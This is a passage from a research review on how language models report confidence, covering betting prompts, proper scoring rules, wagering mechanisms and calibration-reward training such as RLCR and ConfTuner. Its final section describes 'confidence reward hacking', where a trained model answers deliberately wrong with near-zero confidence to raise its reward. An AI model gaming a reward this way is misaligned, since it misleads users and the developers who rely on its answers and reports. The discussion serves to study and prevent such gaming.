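In the other setting, a model answered a question and the user replied that the answer was wrong. A consistent model should defer to the user more often on answers it was less sure of. With confidence measured by token probabilities, the average rank correlation between confidence and standing by the answer was 0.88 for GPT-4o mini and 0.84 for GPT-4o, but only 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly more likely to defer when it was more confident.

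Better-calibrated models didn't reliably behave more consistently. Across the betting, search and challenge experiments, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17. That figure is rough because each comparison included seven models or fewer, but it fits the RiskEval results, in which models stated moderate confidence and then took risks that only near-certainty would justify.

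In a small follow-up, the researchers added a request for a percentage to the system prompt of the three open models in the challenge experiment. The average correlation between confidence and standing firm rose by 0.19 when confidence was measured by repeated sampling, but by only 0.01 when it was measured by token probabilities. So asking for a number may sometimes make a model's behaviour more consistent, even without a stake.

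### A bet in name only

Calling a number a bet doesn't by itself attach a stake to it. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates among ten models on policy questions. After each of three speeches, each debater privately wrote a "confidence bet" from 0 to 100 for its chance of winning. The researchers encouraged the models to think of this number as a dollar amount.

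The payoffs are spelled out only in a later prompt, given to a model that compared the bets with the debaters' private reasoning. Each debater starts with 100 tokens, the winner receives its own bet and its opponent's, and the loser forfeits its bet. This rule can be read in two ways. If the winner gets its own stake back plus its opponent's bet, a larger stake increases the possible loss but not the possible gain, so the best bet is zero however confident the debater is. If the winner also gains an extra amount equal to its own bet, the bet is at even odds and the best choice is to bet everything or nothing. Under either reading, a debater's best strategy is not to bet its probability of winning.

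At least one debater considered the payoffs when betting. It was arguing against a copy of itself and rated its own side only slightly stronger. In its private notes, it reasoned that the copy would also bet a lot, so it should bet the maximum to get the largest return. Anyone who read that bet as a probability would have wrongly concluded that the model was certain.

Most of the bets probably worked as ordinary confidence reports, but they were far too high. Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' probabilities should average 50%. The average bet was 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 after the closing ones. In 62% of the debates, both sides' final bets were above 75. When models debated copies of themselves, the average still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. Even when the prompt gave the chance of winning as exactly 50%, the average rose from 50.0 to 57.1.

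These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. A larger problem is that every debater stated its confidence as a bet, so the experiment can't show whether the betting language raised the numbers, lowered them or had no effect. The debaters also won or lost nothing between speeches. In debates between copies of the same model, telling each debater to consider why its opponent might win, as well as why it might win itself, reduced the rise in the average bet over the debate from 11 points to 3.

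### Replaying a scored game

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scored models on their own answers and then showed them the results. The experiments described so far either didn't show models their scores or scored them on how well they predicted other models. In the *REHEARSE* confidence game, a model answers 50 four-option multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. It states a confidence between 25% and 99% and receives points under a version of the log score.

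| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | +55 | −87 |
| 99% | +60 | −187 |

The researchers then place a record of all 50 rounds before each new question. For every round, the record lists the model's answer, its confidence, the correct answer, the points and running averages. It also contains a verdict, such as "You are currently overconfident." They instruct the model to study this feedback and adjust its confidence if it was too high or too low. The new question carries no points.

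Fang and colleagues tested four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini) on hard academic questions, trivia and school mathematics. In some conditions they also told the models to think step by step, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the game from that of reasoning.

| Condition | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
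| Game record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

The combined method cut ECE by 58%. Most of that reduction came from reasoning, largely because it made more answers correct. Gemma answered 30% of the school mathematics problems correctly without reasoning and 95% with it, while its ECE fell from 0.689 to 0.035. Gemma's confidence seems to have been close to 100% in both cases.

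The game record lowered ECE by about 0.03 whether or not the models reasoned first. This improvement is modest, and a simple correction of the confidence numbers might also achieve it. The effect on AUROC was mixed. Without reasoning, the record raised AUROC from 0.558 to 0.651 for Gemma and from 0.565 to 0.606 for Llama. The record lowered AUROC from 0.720 to 0.684 for o3-mini and from 0.721 to 0.692 for gpt-oss-20B. It may therefore have helped Gemma and Llama, whose confidence had barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, while making the other two models' confidence slightly worse at distinguishing them.

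A general warning about overconfidence can also worsen calibration where a model is already well calibrated. On school mathematics, gpt-oss-20B started with an ECE of only 0.011. The game record alone raised it to 0.049, probably by making the model too cautious about problems it could solve.

Fang and colleagues present their method as needing no labelled data for calibration, and they don't compare it with methods that do. But the game can't produce scores without an answer key for its 50 questions. A fair comparison would include a method that uses the same 50 graded answers to correct the model's confidence directly. For example, if a model averaged 83% confidence in the game but got 65% of the answers right, a program could lower its later confidence estimates. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the game adds anything beyond showing that the model is overconfident.

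### Feedback or incentive?

The confidence game gives a model both an incentive to report information it already has and feedback that provides new information about its past errors. Changing the scoring rule helps to separate their effects.

In one comparison, Fang and colleagues replaced the log score with a symmetric linear rule. A right answer at confidence c earns c − 0.25 points, and a wrong one loses the same amount. This is a form of the linear rule that rewards exaggeration, though they call it strictly proper. A model maximizes its expected points by reporting 99% whenever it is more than 50% sure and 25% whenever it is less sure.

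The linear rule worked almost as well as the log score. Across two models and two sets of questions, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.19 with the linear rule and 0.18 with the log score, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. The linear rule should have made the models' confidence much worse if they had been responding to the incentive, so they don't seem to have identified which reports would score highest.

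The models probably followed the feedback. The prompt describes the scores as a measure of calibration, which is false for the linear rule, and instructs the models to adjust. Under either rule, the record also includes an explicit verdict when a model is overconfident. The researchers didn't test the verdicts without the scores, so the points may have contributed nothing. A sentence giving the model's average confidence and accuracy might work as well as the game.

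Longer games did not consistently improve calibration, which also suggests that the models learned that their confidence was generally too high, rather than which individual answers deserve doubt. In three of four comparisons, a record of 10 rounds gave an ECE as low as a record of 50, or slightly lower. The exception was Gemma on school mathematics, where 50 rounds did better. A model can learn from a few rounds that it is overconfident, but more examples should have helped more consistently if it were learning about individual answers.

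The choice of scoring rule could still matter a great deal in prompting, because a newer model that calculates expected points might find that the linear rule favours 99%. A proper rule is safer because it works both for a model that follows the feedback and for one that tries to maximise its score.

### Wagers among several forecasters

When several models forecast the same event, someone has to decide how much weight to give each forecast. Weighting by stated confidence rewards exaggeration, especially if the models belong to different companies that each want influence or payment. Todasco suggests that future markets among models use proper scoring rules instead of even-odds bets. Economists already have mechanisms that combine such rules with wagers.

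In the weighted-score mechanism, which Lambert and colleagues published in 2008, each forecaster reports a probability and puts up a stake. The mechanism gives every forecast a proper score, averages the scores with the stakes as weights, and pays each forecaster

stake × (own score − weighted average score).

Suppose three models forecast whether a bill will pass, and a forecast's score is 1 minus its squared error.

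| Model | Probability | Stake | Payout if the bill passes | Payout if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | +15.75 | −39.25 |
| B | 60% | 100 | +0.75 | +5.75 |
| C | 50% | 200 | −16.50 | +33.50 |

The payouts always add up to zero, so whoever runs the mechanism can't lose money. A forecaster maximizes its expected payout by reporting honestly, because the payout rises with its own score and the score is proper. But model B makes a profit whatever happens, because its forecast lies between the other two. A forecaster with access to the others' reports could earn this profit without any information about the bill.

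The stakes are less informative than the forecasts. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, point out that a rational forecaster will stake either nothing or as much as it can. To see why, let w be its stake, W the total staked by the others, s its score and a the others' weighted average score. The payout formula then simplifies to

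(s − a) × wW/(w + W).

The fraction grows with w, so a forecaster who expects to beat the others should stake the maximum, and one who expects to do worse should stake nothing. The same all-or-nothing result holds for a single bettor who maximizes points.

Luo and colleagues solve this by charging more for larger stakes. In their mechanism, WALLA, the payout is

w × (s − b − kw),

where b is a benchmark that depends only on the other forecasters and k is a constant. If a forecaster expects to beat the benchmark by an amount d, its expected payout is wd − kw², which is highest at w = d/(2k). With k set at 0.001, an expected lead of 0.01 calls for a stake of 5, and a lead of 0.09 calls for a stake of 45.

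These stakes measure a model's expected advantage over the other forecasters, not its confidence. Under the squared-error score, a forecaster with probability p has an expected lead of (p − r)² over a benchmark forecast of r. If a model's probability is 90% and the benchmark is 60%, its expected lead is 0.09. If both are 95%, its expected lead is zero and it should stake nothing, even though it is highly confident. The model reports its probability separately, in the forecast that accompanies the stake.

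The proof that honest forecasting is best is also stronger for WALLA than for the older mechanism. Lambert and colleagues had to assume that forecasters wouldn't change their beliefs after seeing each other's reports. In WALLA, a forecaster's reports don't affect its own benchmark, so an honest forecast is best whatever the others do and however the forecaster formed its belief. In exchange, the operator may have to pay out more than it collects, although it can cap that loss. One version of WALLA still allows guaranteed profits like model B's, while the other rules them out but no longer guarantees that a forecaster's expected payout falls when a rival's forecast improves.

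Luo and colleagues tried the mechanism on medical, scientific and general knowledge questions and on a forecasting benchmark. In some tests, the models had different abilities or saw different private information. WALLA's combined forecasts were about as good as those from methods that train a central system to weight or choose between the models.

A small network used each language model's activations to set its stake, after learning from past payouts how much to stake. The language models didn't choose stakes by reasoning about payoffs in a prompt, and the stake was a training reward rather than play money as in the games. The experiment suggests that a model's activations contain usable information about when that model is likely to outperform others, but it doesn't show that the model could express this information as a bet if asked. The network can also learn good stakes for poor forecasts,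 so successful wagering under WALLA doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are well calibrated.

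## Training a model on a scoring rule

Unlike a stake described in a prompt, a training reward can work even on a model that doesn't try to earn points.

### One training step

Damani and colleagues named their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A training step works like this:

1. The model writes several responses to the same question. Each contains some reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how uncertain the answer is, and a confidence between 0 and 1.
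2. A program checks each answer against the answer key.
3. The program calculates a reward for each response, which is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between the confidence and that outcome.
4. The training algorithm shifts the weights so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others become less likely.

Damani and colleagues used a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm that compares each response with the others in its group. Suppose a group of four responses has an average reward of 0.15.

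| Answer and confidence | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | +0.84 |
| Right, 30% | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 | +0.36 |
| Wrong, 90% | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 | −0.96 |
| Wrong, 30% | 0 − 0.09 = −0.09 | −0.24 |

Confident errors get the strongest correction. But no single training step teaches the model to report honest confidence, because a right answer always scores higher at 90% confidence than at 30%, and a wrong answer always scores lower. Honest reporting gives the best score only on average over many questions. If the model is right on 30% of a set of questions that look alike to it, it averages 0.09 per question by reporting 30% and -0.27 by reporting 90%.

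If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p as its confidence, the reward is p² on average. This rises with p, so the reward also favours the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward favours both honest confidence and the most likely answer. If the confidence term is given more weight, however, a deliberately wrong answer can sometimes earn more.

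### What RLCR changed

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs from the text, so the model sometimes had to guess. They trained another copy with a reward for correctness only and asked it for its confidence afterwards. They tested both copies on new HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar datasets, which covered trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

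| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After correctness-only training, the ECE equaled the error rate on both kinds of task (37% and 46%) and the AUROC was at chance, as happens when a model says it is about 100% sure of everything. The model could have brought its ECE on HotpotQA close to zero by always saying 63%, but its AUROC would have stayed at 0.50. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is therefore better evidence for RLCR than the drop in ECE.

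On the unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's AUROC was almost the same as on HotpotQA, but its ECE was seven times as high. So the model's confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as before, though they matched its actual accuracy much less closely. On a new task, it would make sense to check the low-confidence answers first, but not to assume that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

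The classifier in the table was a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether an answer was right from the question and the first model's solution. It nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA but ranked answers less well on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers repeated the experiment with mathematics problems, the classifier had a higher AUROC than RLCR on the kind of problem used in training (0.78 against 0.67) and the same ECE (0.10). RLCR caught up when the researchers first showed the model 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

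RLCR changes the reward used in ordinary training and has the model write about its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues separated these two changes by adding the written analysis to the correctness-only model and removing it from the RLCR model at test time.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 |
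| RLCR, without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR, with analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the model to reflect on its uncertainty, with nothing at stake, helped only a little.

Another group repeated the experiment, with less favourable results. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics and also found that RLCR reduced ECE substantially compared with correctness-only training. But on unfamiliar tasks, Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of only 0.54 after RLCR. The newer Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.65 before any of this training, 0.55 after correctness-only training and 0.66 after RLCR. So for Qwen3-8B, the confidence reward seems to have preserved an ability that correctness-only training damaged, but improved it little.

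RLCR also reduced accuracy on mathematics in all three models, by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for a Llama model. Lee and Lee's method also asks the model how sure it is of its reasoning, and penalizes high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. It lowered the ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B, and reduced accuracy less than RLCR did.

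### Leaving the answers alone

A developer can avoid harming a model's answers by training only its confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as a betting game in which higher confidence is a larger bet. The model first answers a trivia question. The researchers then treat the question and answer as fixed text, have the model write a confidence from 0 to 10, and reward that number with the log score, capped at the extremes. Because the answer is fixed, the model can't raise its reward by choosing a different one.

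This experiment compares a stake with a plain request more cleanly than RLCR does, because accuracy stayed at 63.1%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. The trained confidence scores therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than two standard external measures of the model's confidence, token probabilities (AUROC 0.78) and agreement among repeated samples (0.82). A classifier trained on the model's activations had a slightly lower ECE (0.019 against 0.023) but also a lower AUROC (0.82).

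The improvement in ranking again transferred more reliably than that in calibration. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On questions about common sense, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64 but ECE didn't improve.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do without reinforcement learning. Just before a model writes its confidence, it has a probability for each possible number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner takes the squared error that each number would produce and averages these errors, using the model's probabilities as weights. Suppose the answer is wrong and the model would write "90" with probability 60% and "30" with probability 40%. The loss is

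0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.486 + 0.036 = 0.522.

After a wrong answer, training lowers this loss by moving probability from "90" to "30" and even smaller numbers. After a right answer, it moves probability toward larger numbers. Over many questions, a model does best by putting all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

This gives the model the same incentive as a Brier reward on its confidence, but reinforcement learning tries one number at a time, while ConfTuner learns from all 101 at once. On HotpotQA, ConfTuner cut ECE from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B.

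### Averaging over risk thresholds

Wu and colleagues trained a model's answers and confidence together, using a reward averaged over risk thresholds. This reward matches RLCR's when every threshold is equally common. They trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.72 to 0.90. Accuracy rose from 29% to about 40%, slightly more than with correctness-only training. GPT-5, which was only asked for its confidence, answered 68% of the problems correctly, but its AUROC was much lower than the trained model's, at 0.71.

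Wu and colleagues then tested the small model on factual questions from SimpleQA without further training. Its AUROC was 0.70, up from 0.56 before the mathematics training, so its confidence had become better at separating right answers from wrong ones even outside mathematics. But it answered only about 6% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error was 0.46, which suggests that it typically claimed to be about 50% sure and greatly overestimated its knowledge of obscure facts.

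The methods used different models and questions, so the table below shows how much each one changed a model, not which one is best.

| Method | What the training rewards | ECE on familiar tasks | ECE on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness minus squared confidence error | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B | Log score, with answers fixed | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.45 → 0.11 (medicine), 0.28 → 0.29 (common sense) |
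| ConfTuner, Llama-3.1-8B | Low squared error, averaged over possible numbers | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| Averaged thresholds, Qwen3-4B | Points averaged over all risk thresholds | 0.63 → 0.18 | 0.82 → 0.46 |

The starting point for RLCR is correctness-only training, while for the others it is the model before training. Wu and colleagues used a smoothed version of ECE.

### How the algorithm can undo a proper rule

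A reward formula that rewards honesty most doesn't guarantee honest reports, because the training algorithm may change the rewards before using them. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. This is meant to put easy and hard questions on a similar scale, but it can cause dishonest reports to be rewarded more than honest ones.

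Suppose a model has to predict an event that happens 80% of the time, and a group contains two predictions, 80% and 90%. The reward is the log score.

| Outcome | How often | Score for 80% | Score for 90% | Lead of 90% over 80% | Lead after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 80% | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.12 | +2 |
| Event doesn't happen | 20% | −1.61 | −2.30 | −0.69 | −2 |
| Average | | −0.50 | −0.54 | −0.04 | +1.2 |

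Before the division, the honest prediction scores higher on average, because the overconfident one loses heavily when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the rare large loss count no more than the frequent small gain. The overconfident prediction then scores higher on average, and training pushes the model towards 99%.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed this with simulated events whose true probabilities were known. Under standard GRPO, a simple model learned to predict 99% for every event with a probability above 50% and 1% for every event below it. Its ECE was 0.239, and it fell to 0.002 when the researchers left out the division by the standard deviation. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, although the model was about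 equally accurate at picking the likelier outcome either way. Two other common training algorithms, which don't use this division, also produced calibrated predictions.

In this task, all the predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome. When a model reports confidence in its own answers, a group can contain both right and wrong answers, so the effect is less regular. But it should return whenever the model gives the same answer in every response, because the answers are then all right or all wrong. Tan and colleagues left out the division when they compared reward formulas.

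Their results show that the choice of formula can also bias a model's confidence. They designed several proper rewards that penalize overconfidence more or less heavily than underconfidence, and trained three small models on them. Models trained with rewards that penalized overconfidence less generally became more overconfident. One extremely lenient reward left a model almost as overconfident as correctness-only training did, while the RLCR reward produced good calibration.

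### Training a model to obey a stated threshold

A developer could also train a model to answer or abstain according to a threshold stated in the prompt, rather than to state a number. Wu and colleagues tried this before they turned to averaged thresholds. For each question, they drew a random threshold t and set the penalty for errors to match. The model learned to abstain more, but by about the same amount at every threshold, and it abstained even when errors carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once.

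*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces most of the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of four responses contains two abstentions, which score 0, and two errors. At a threshold of 50%, each error scores −1, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the abstentions +1 and the errors −1. At a threshold of 90%, each error scores −9, and the average and standard deviation are nine times as large, so the adjusted rewards are the same and the model is trained the same way whichever threshold the prompt states. The adjusted rewards depend partly on the threshold only when a group contains right answers, errors and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

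After He and colleagues removed the division, a few questions with high thresholds could dominate the training, because an error at a threshold of 99% loses 99 points. Multiplying all the points at a given threshold by 1 − t fixes this without changing when answering is the better choice. At 90%, a right answer then earns 0.1 points and an error loses 0.9. But when the researchers used these smaller rewards from the start, the model again failed to distinguish the thresholds, so they began with the full penalties and shrank them gradually during training.

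With this method, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 abstained on about 19% of questions at a 10% threshold and about 49% at a 90% threshold. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Restoring the division removed the differences between thresholds, which supports the explanation. Moon's small models had largely ignored similar instructions, so a reward in training can teach a model to respond to stakes that a prompt only describes.

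The model's accuracy still fell below the highest thresholds. It did worst on a checked version of SimpleQA, where it could answer only about 5% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy there fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 38 percentage points, close to the maximum of 45.

He and colleagues also compared their method with RLCR, using a program to discard RLCR's answers when the stated confidence was below the threshold. RLCR earned slightly more points per question with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214) and slightly fewer with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.236 against 0.261). RLCR's confidences were always multiples of 10%, so the program discarded the same answers at a threshold of 81% as at 89%. The model trained on stated thresholds, by contrast, adjusted its behaviour in steps of about one percentage point on competition mathematics.

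### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

RLCR applies one reward to the whole response. If only correctness counted, both right answers in the group of four responses above would score 0.5 points above average. Under RLCR, the one with 30% confidence scores only 0.36 above average, so the training step reinforces its reasoning less because of the confidence stated afterwards.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that accuracy and calibration conflict whenever a model is overconfident. The proof assumes that a model's more confident responses are more often right. Training can lower average confidence by making confident responses rarer, but this also makes right answers rarer. The result applies when confidence is a property of the whole response, and it describes the direction of a single training step, not the end of training. It therefore doesn't contradict Damani and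 colleagues' proof that the best policy under RLCR is both accurate and calibrated, though training may stop well short of that policy.

The proposed remedy, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), puts a marker between the answer and the confidence. The correctness reward trains only the text before the marker, and the confidence reward trains only the number after it. The table compares three ways of training Qwen3-8B on mathematics. AIME is an American school mathematics competition.

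| Training | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | ECE | Average accuracy on five tests | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 40.0% | 0.515 | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 32.8% | 0.224 | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 41.6% | 0.188 | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR's large drop in accuracy on AIME 2024 may be partly chance, because the competition has only 30 problems. Its average drop over the five tests was less than one point. The correctness-only model averaged 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence, so the request alone seems to have lowered its accuracy by about three points. On one programming test, RLCR reduced accuracy from 32.0% to 26.7%, while DCPO kept it at 31.4%. The best evidence that separating DCPO's two rewards helps is that merging them again lowered average accuracy to 57.3% and doubled ECE to 0.258.

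DCPO's confidence reward is one of two that Tan and colleagues identify as improper. It subtracts the absolute difference between the model's confidence and a target, and the target combines whether this answer is right with the share of right answers in its group. Suppose 70% of a group is right and the two parts count equally. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones is penalized least if it reports 85%, although its true chance of being right is 70%. DCPO's low ECE shows that a flawed rule can still work well in practice, but a developer could keep the separate rewards and replace the absolute difference with a squared error.

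### From small models to large ones

All the models trained in these experiments are open models with at most 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Researchers at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's owner, developed two of the methods, the averaged thresholds and the trained stated thresholds. So at least one large developer has worked on this kind of training, although both papers describe experiments on Alibaba's Qwen models, not on ByteDance's own products.

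Test results can't show whether a laboratory trains its main models on a scoring rule. When Wu and colleagues asked large models for their confidence on BeyondAIME, accuracy rose clearly with stated confidence for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, but barely for the other models. A scoring-rule reward could have produced this pattern, but so could other training data or a different way of rewarding hedged answers. Both models also have successors, to which the result may not apply.

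### A belief or a well-fitted number

Suppose a trained model gives 60% confidence that David Fincher directed a film. That figure may reflect how firmly the model recalls the fact, or it may be the model's learned success rate on film questions in general, applied without regard to this film. The reward is the same in both cases if the 60% is accurate.

The separate classifiers show that a model can estimate confidence well on familiar questions without access to the internal state of the model that answered. Damani and colleagues' classifier was given only the other model's written solution, yet it nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA and beat it on mathematics. However, the classifier started from the same base model, so the same questions were probably hard for both models.

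Damani and colleagues offer three possible reasons for RLCR's advantage over the classifier on unfamiliar tasks: the model writes about its uncertainty before giving a number, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training, and it can use the same internal information for its answer and its confidence. Only the last would mean that the model reports on its own state. The written analysis may account for RLCR's entire lead in ECE, because without it the model's ECE on unfamiliar tasks was 0.26, slightly worse than the classifier's 0.24. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the other two. Lee and Lee's result for Qwen3-8B is also evidence against training having taught the model a new ability, because the model ranked its answers about equally well before training.

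The results from Rewarding Doubt are harder to explain as group averages, because the model's stated confidence after training distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities or repeated samples did. In Cacioli's test of a small Gemma model, the activations contained much more information about which answers were right than the stated confidence did, so training may have taught the Llama model to report information of this kind. But if a model's "belief" in an answer means how often it gives that answer when asked repeatedly, training made the stated confidence more accurate by moving it away from the belief.

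A model's confidences should also be coherent, which means that those it gives to contradictory answers should not total more than 1. Damani and colleagues added up the confidences that a model gave to different answers to the same question. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar tasks, the model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers, so its totals were often above 1, though closer to it than the correctness-only model's. The unfamiliar tasks are the more informative test, because the good totals on HotpotQA may simply follow from good calibration.

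*Reaching Beyond the Mode*, a later study from the same group, trains a model to list several answers with a confidence for each. In one example, the model gives a patient a 40% chance of tuberculosis, 30% of pneumonia and 30% of bronchitis. When only one answer can be right, the model earns the formatting reward only if its confidences add up to no more than 1. Totals within this limit are therefore not evidence that the model's beliefs are coherent.

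ConfTuner's results are consistent with an underlying signal. Li and colleagues trained models to give percentages, then asked them to say "high", "medium" or "low" instead. The words separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly less well than the percentages did, and better than the words of models trained with other methods. The models had therefore learned more than when to write particular digits, but they may have learned only the accuracy rate for each kind of question, which they could also express in words.

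Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by teaching a trained model the directors of 100 obscure films, without further training on confidence. They could then ask it about those films and 100 similar ones. If the model's confidence is based on its own state, it should rise only for the films it was taught. If it is based on a general rate for obscure films, it should be the same for both sets.

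The method that Kumaran and colleagues used on Gemma would give a more direct test. Before training, researchers could find the activations that carry the model's confidence signal, then change those activations after training and see whether the stated number changes too. They would have to identify the signal beforehand because training alters the whole model, so a match found only afterwards might mean that the reward had changed the signal to fit the number.

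Another check is to look at choices that the training never rewarded, such as whether to search for an answer or give way when a user objects. A model with a real estimate of its own reliability should use it in making these choices. If the choices match the model's stated confidence more closely after training than before, the training has changed more than the numbers the model reports.

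## Ways to earn a good score without honest confidence

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who can't affect the event, such as a meteorologist predicting rain, expects to score best by reporting their true confidence. But a language model that reports its confidence in its own answer also writes that answer, so it can score well by deliberately answering wrong and reporting low confidence.

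Suppose a developer rewards a model using only the Brier score. If the model has 70% confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and reports it, it loses 0.21 points on average. If it answers "Napoleon" with 0% confidence, it loses nothing. The 0% confidence is accurate because Napoleon can't be the right answer, but the response leaves out the model's 70% confidence in Fincher.

A model can raise a confidence-based reward by answering wrongly or not at all and reporting low confidence. Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking". They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on four sets of questions. When the reward was only the Brier score or only the log score, the model's accuracy fell to about zero on all four.

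### How much weight confidence can have

The obvious remedy is to add a point for a right answer, as RLCR does. Whether one point is enough depends on how heavily the reward weights confidence. Suppose a right answer at confidence c earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc², where k is the weight. A model that has probability p of being right and reports it honestly earns on average

p − k[p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = p − kp(1 − p).

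The slope of this reward as p changes is 1 − k + 2kp. It is lowest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − k, so the reward rises with p over its whole range only if k is at most 1. If k is larger, an honest attempt earns less than zero whenever p is between 0 and 1 − 1/k. A deliberate error at 0% confidence earns zero, so it scores higher on those questions.

The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt. In the last column, a right answer earns 1 + ln c and a wrong one earns ln(1 − c).

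| Chance of being right | Brier term, k = 1 | Brier term, k = 2 | Log term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With k = 2, a deliberate error beats an honest attempt when the chance of being right is below 50%. With the log term, this threshold rises to about 65%.

Tan and colleagues prove that any smooth proper reward is safe if, at 0% confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. A developer can therefore test a reward by checking that one confidence level. The slope of the honest model's average reward at confidence p equals the reward for a right answer at p minus the reward for a wrong one. This gap is smallest at 0%, because rewards for right answers rise with confidence and rewards for wrong ones fall. With the Brier term, a right answer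 at 0% confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward passes if k is at most 1. With the log term, the right answer earns minus infinity, so the reward fails whatever the term's weight, unless something limits the confidence the model can report.

A menu of answer-or-abstain bets always passes the test, because a model that reports 0% accepts none of the bets and so earns the same whether it is right or wrong. Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every reward that passes is such a menu, possibly with fixed amounts added that are at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones.

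### What trained models did

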